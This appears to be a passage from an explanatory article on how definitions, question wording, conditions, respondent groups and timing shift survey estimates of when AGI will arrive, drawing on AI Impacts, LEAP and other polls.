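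Definitions also matter at the early end of the range. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said AGI has already been achieved, but he meant an agent that makes an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects AGI "within the next couple years", by which he means AI that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer, though with uneven skill.

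People's definition of "AGI" can also change over time. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says he would probably have called today's systems AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. He now considers the ability to learn from experience a missing piece, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. A survey that asks only about "AGI" can therefore get later dates from people who haven't changed their minds about the technology. AI Impacts largely avoids this problem by keeping the wording of its questions nearly the same in each survey.

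LEAP has a precise definition too, but its requirement that AGI be commercially available could delay the date by years. A system that its developer kept for internal use would not count, even if it outperformed every professional. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies and universities, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.

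### How the question is phrased

Grace and colleagues also tested two ways of asking when an event would happen. They gave half the respondents fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked how likely the event was to happen by each. They gave the other half fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked for the year by which the event would reach each probability.

The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was about 2057 (34 years away) when respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and about 2040 (17 years away) when they gave years for fixed probabilities. The published date of 2047 gives the two versions of the question equal weight.

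A plausible explanation is that people without a firm view spread their answers across whatever scale they see. Someone asked how likely a milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years might answer 20%, 40% and 70%, which puts even odds about thirty years away. If asked instead when the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, the same person might answer 5, 15 and 40 years. AI Impacts found the same effect in its earlier survey rounds, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know which version of the question gets more accurate answers.

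This is the cleanest comparison in any of the surveys, because the two halves were chosen at random and asked about the same event. The difference in how the question was asked doubled the estimated waiting time. If two surveys also differ in how the question was asked, their respondents may hold the same views even when their dates for human-level AI are ten or fifteen years apart.

Unusual wording can also mislead the people who report a survey. LEAP's panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would eventually say each description came closest to the truth. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute's report presented as if it were a 23% probability.

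The probability that progress will be rapid is different from the share of a panel expected to judge it rapid. One forecaster might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to judge it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. Both would write 23%, although the first gives rapid progress no chance. Critics, including the pseudonymous writer titotal, pointed out that the Forecasting Research Institute had confused the two quantities, and the institute corrected its report. Its *Introducing LEAP* now has the same correction: the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

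LEAP's AGI question doesn't have this fault, because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree. But the forecast is still about when a majority will hold an opinion, not when a technical event will happen, and the majority could be slow to form.

### Conditions on the forecast

The LEAP dates of 2050 and 2047 apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. A forecaster who held exactly the median expert's views would give that an 80% chance. Their overall chance of AGI would be 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065, reaching 50% about halfway between, in 2057 or 2058.

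That difference of seven or eight years is small because most of the panel considers AGI before 2100 likely. For a sceptic, the difference could be decades. Somebody who gives AGI a 55% chance before 2100 might also answer "2050" to the conditional question, but their overall forecast would not reach 50% until the last years of the century. Two people can therefore give the same conditional median even if one of them thinks AGI may well never come.

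The AI Impacts condition that science continues undisturbed probably matters less. If there is a 10% chance that a war or another disaster stops the research before 2047, the 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by that year drops to 45%. With that chance rising by two percentage points a year, it would reach 50% about two and a half years later.

### Who answers

On LEAP's AGI question, experts' and superforecasters' forecasts differed by three years. The panel also forecast when an AI model would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

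In another study, Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and colleagues showed three scenarios for AI in 2030 to 69 economists, 52 specialists in the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that the groups assigned similar probabilities to the scenarios, though the superforecasters leaned towards slower progress. Forecasts differed far more within groups than between them.

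The division that probably matters most is between employees of the leading AI companies and everybody else, and neither comparison isolates it. In the interviews with 25 researchers, those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. The people who ran the 2024 AI Impacts survey think it probably under-represents company researchers, because the companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. If company researchers expect human-level AI sooner, a more complete sample would give a date before 2042.

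The estimates may also depend on who replies. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 round and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%. It kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. In 2023 about 15% responded. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI's risks may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently.

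This could change the estimate considerably. If the tenth who answered gave an average chance of 50% by 2042, and the rest would have given 30%, the average for everyone invited would be 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 30% = 32%. In the journal version of the 2023 study, Korzekwa and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but a group defined by something like country or career stage can respond at a normal rate even if its least interested members all ignore the invitation.

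Forecasts also vary with researchers' backgrounds. In 2023, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents did. This is only a correlation, so the difference could reflect their age, employer or specialty as much as where they studied.

Universities and companies also reward different public statements. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how AI researchers acquired a reputation for overpromising, which led to the "AI winters", when interest and funding collapsed. Academics have since preferred rigorous results to predictions. Naming an early date can make an academic look foolish, but it may help a chief executive attract investors. Company staff have seen unreleased models, so their early dates could reflect knowledge as well as self-interest, and a survey can't separate the two.

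### When they answer

The AI Impacts survey's forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Most of that shift probably reflects a real change in opinion, although the survey also changed. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents and drew them from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that the extra venues had no notable effect on opinion. Respondents who are asked how likely the event is by fixed years give later dates, yet even they put it 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both versions of the question combined in 2022.

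Forecasts for particular abilities barely moved: across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the average 50% date came forward by only one year, and 11 tasks moved later. Part of the contrast arises because most of these tasks were less than ten years away, so a small shift in date is a larger share of the wait. If a task's date moves from 2032 to 2031, for example, the wait falls from ten years in the 2022 survey to eight in the 2023 survey, a drop of 20%. The wait for high-level machine intelligence fell by 37%, from 38 years to 24. Respondents therefore still changed their forecasts more for high-level machine intelligence than for individual tasks, which suggests that a general change of mood contributed.

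LEAP gives better evidence of change over time because it follows the same people. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters judged AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. AI improved quickly in those nine months, but the averages rose only modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

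The panel may have been adjusting too slowly. When the April round opened, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and on 8 May METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings, which would happen by early 2027 at METR's original pace of seven months per doubling. The median expert said 2030, which would be right only if progress slowed sharply.

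A forecaster who expects the next update to move a date earlier should move it now. Someone who gives a 30% chance today might think a forthcoming report is equally likely to raise that to 50% or lower it to 10%. If they expect the report to raise it whatever it finds, 30% is already too low. By this standard the AI Impacts series looks a little suspicious, since its date for every task moved earlier in each round. But three moves in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, and each round had different respondents.

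Individual forecasters have moved their estimates both later and earlier. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the *AI 2027* team thought AGI would probably arrive between 2029 and 2032, because progress had been slower than in its scenario. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates for automated coding earlier again. On 5 November METR published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, and in the following weeks Kokotajlo wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

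Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him with two others. Ajeya Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster killing very large numbers of people within six months. The article notes that even in the AI safety community, most people think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

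These three statements aren't independent evidence. Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano, and all three statements followed the same report, whose most important data Anthropic had redacted. Cotra says the debate needs far more concrete evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that dates should be earlier, but thinks many people were making an update they should have made months before, when Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their pace. He puts the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and warns that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

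### The causes side by side

The next table shows how far the estimated date moves when one factor changes and the others stay as constant as the surveys allow.

| What changes | Comparison | Difference | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | Every task or every occupation, 2023 | 69 years | Preceding questions, and an assumption about science |
| Part of the forecast quoted | 25% date or 75% date, LEAP experts, 2026 | 26 years | Nothing |
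| Phrasing | Fixed probabilities or fixed years, 2023 | 17 years | Nothing apart from chance |
| Time | 2022 or 2023, every task | 13 years | Sample size and number of venues |
| Background | Undergraduate study in Asia or elsewhere, 2023 | 11 years | Possibly age, employer and specialty |
| Condition | With or without "if before 2100", 2026 | 7 or 8 years | Calculated for a forecaster with the median views |
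| Group | Experts or superforecasters, 2026 | 3 years | Each group mixes many kinds of people |

The description of the event makes the largest difference by far, although some of those 69 years must come from the preceding questions. Phrasing matters more than one might expect for a technical detail. The gap between experts and superforecasters is the smallest in the table, at three years, but nobody has asked large samples of company and university researchers the same question, so the effect of who answers may be much larger.

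The effects of these differences can't simply be added up, because a change in phrasing might have less effect on a forecast that is already early. It is also impossible to tell how much each difference contributes to the gap between two separate surveys. LEAP's experts said 2050, and the Metaculus forecasters said 2032 for their stronger version of AGI. The event, the condition and the forecasters all differed, and no survey has varied them one at a time.

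Even a single forecaster's estimate can cover most of the range. Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He leaves the remaining 25% for after 2045 to allow for the possibility that he is fundamentally wrong.

### Does AGI need a new design?

All these dates are for reaching a level of capability, so a respondent who answers "2042" might expect ever larger transformers to get there, or might expect two new architectures along the way.

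Few surveys ask researchers which part of current approaches they doubt. In March 2025, the scientific society AAAI published a survey of 475 AI researchers. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The question gave no date, and a respondent could doubt current approaches because of their training methods rather than the transformer.

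Eighteen months later, 52.4% of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods were enough and 26.2% said they might be. The poll is only weak evidence that confidence in existing methods has grown since the AAAI survey, because the sample was small and the questions differed.

The Cybernews answers show that some researchers expect the breakthrough soon. Of the 103 respondents, 68 said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, and 54 said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. These add up to 122, so at least 19 people gave both answers.

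The larger surveys support the same conclusion, if the AAAI and AI Impacts samples held similar views. The AI Impacts respondents of December 2024 gave an average chance of 50% that machines would do every task better than people by 2042. Even if the 24% who did not doubt scaling were completely certain of this, they would contribute only 24 of the 50 points, and the other 76% would have to give an average chance of about 34% to supply the remaining 26. Some of that 34% may be for scaling succeeding after all, since respondents who called that unlikely did not rule it out. The rest would imply a forecast that a new approach will both appear and prove sufficient within eighteen years.

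AI Impacts also asked in 2023 how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if various inputs had been halved. Respondents thought a slower fall in the price of compute would have slowed progress most, and fewer researchers or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. The differences were small, and Grace and colleagues suspect some respondents misunderstood the question because so many answered 0% or 100%.

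A more useful survey would ask how many more advances AGI requires on the scale of the transformer, and when each is likely to become dominant. It would also help to word the questions differently for two random halves of the sample, since wording alone can double the answer.
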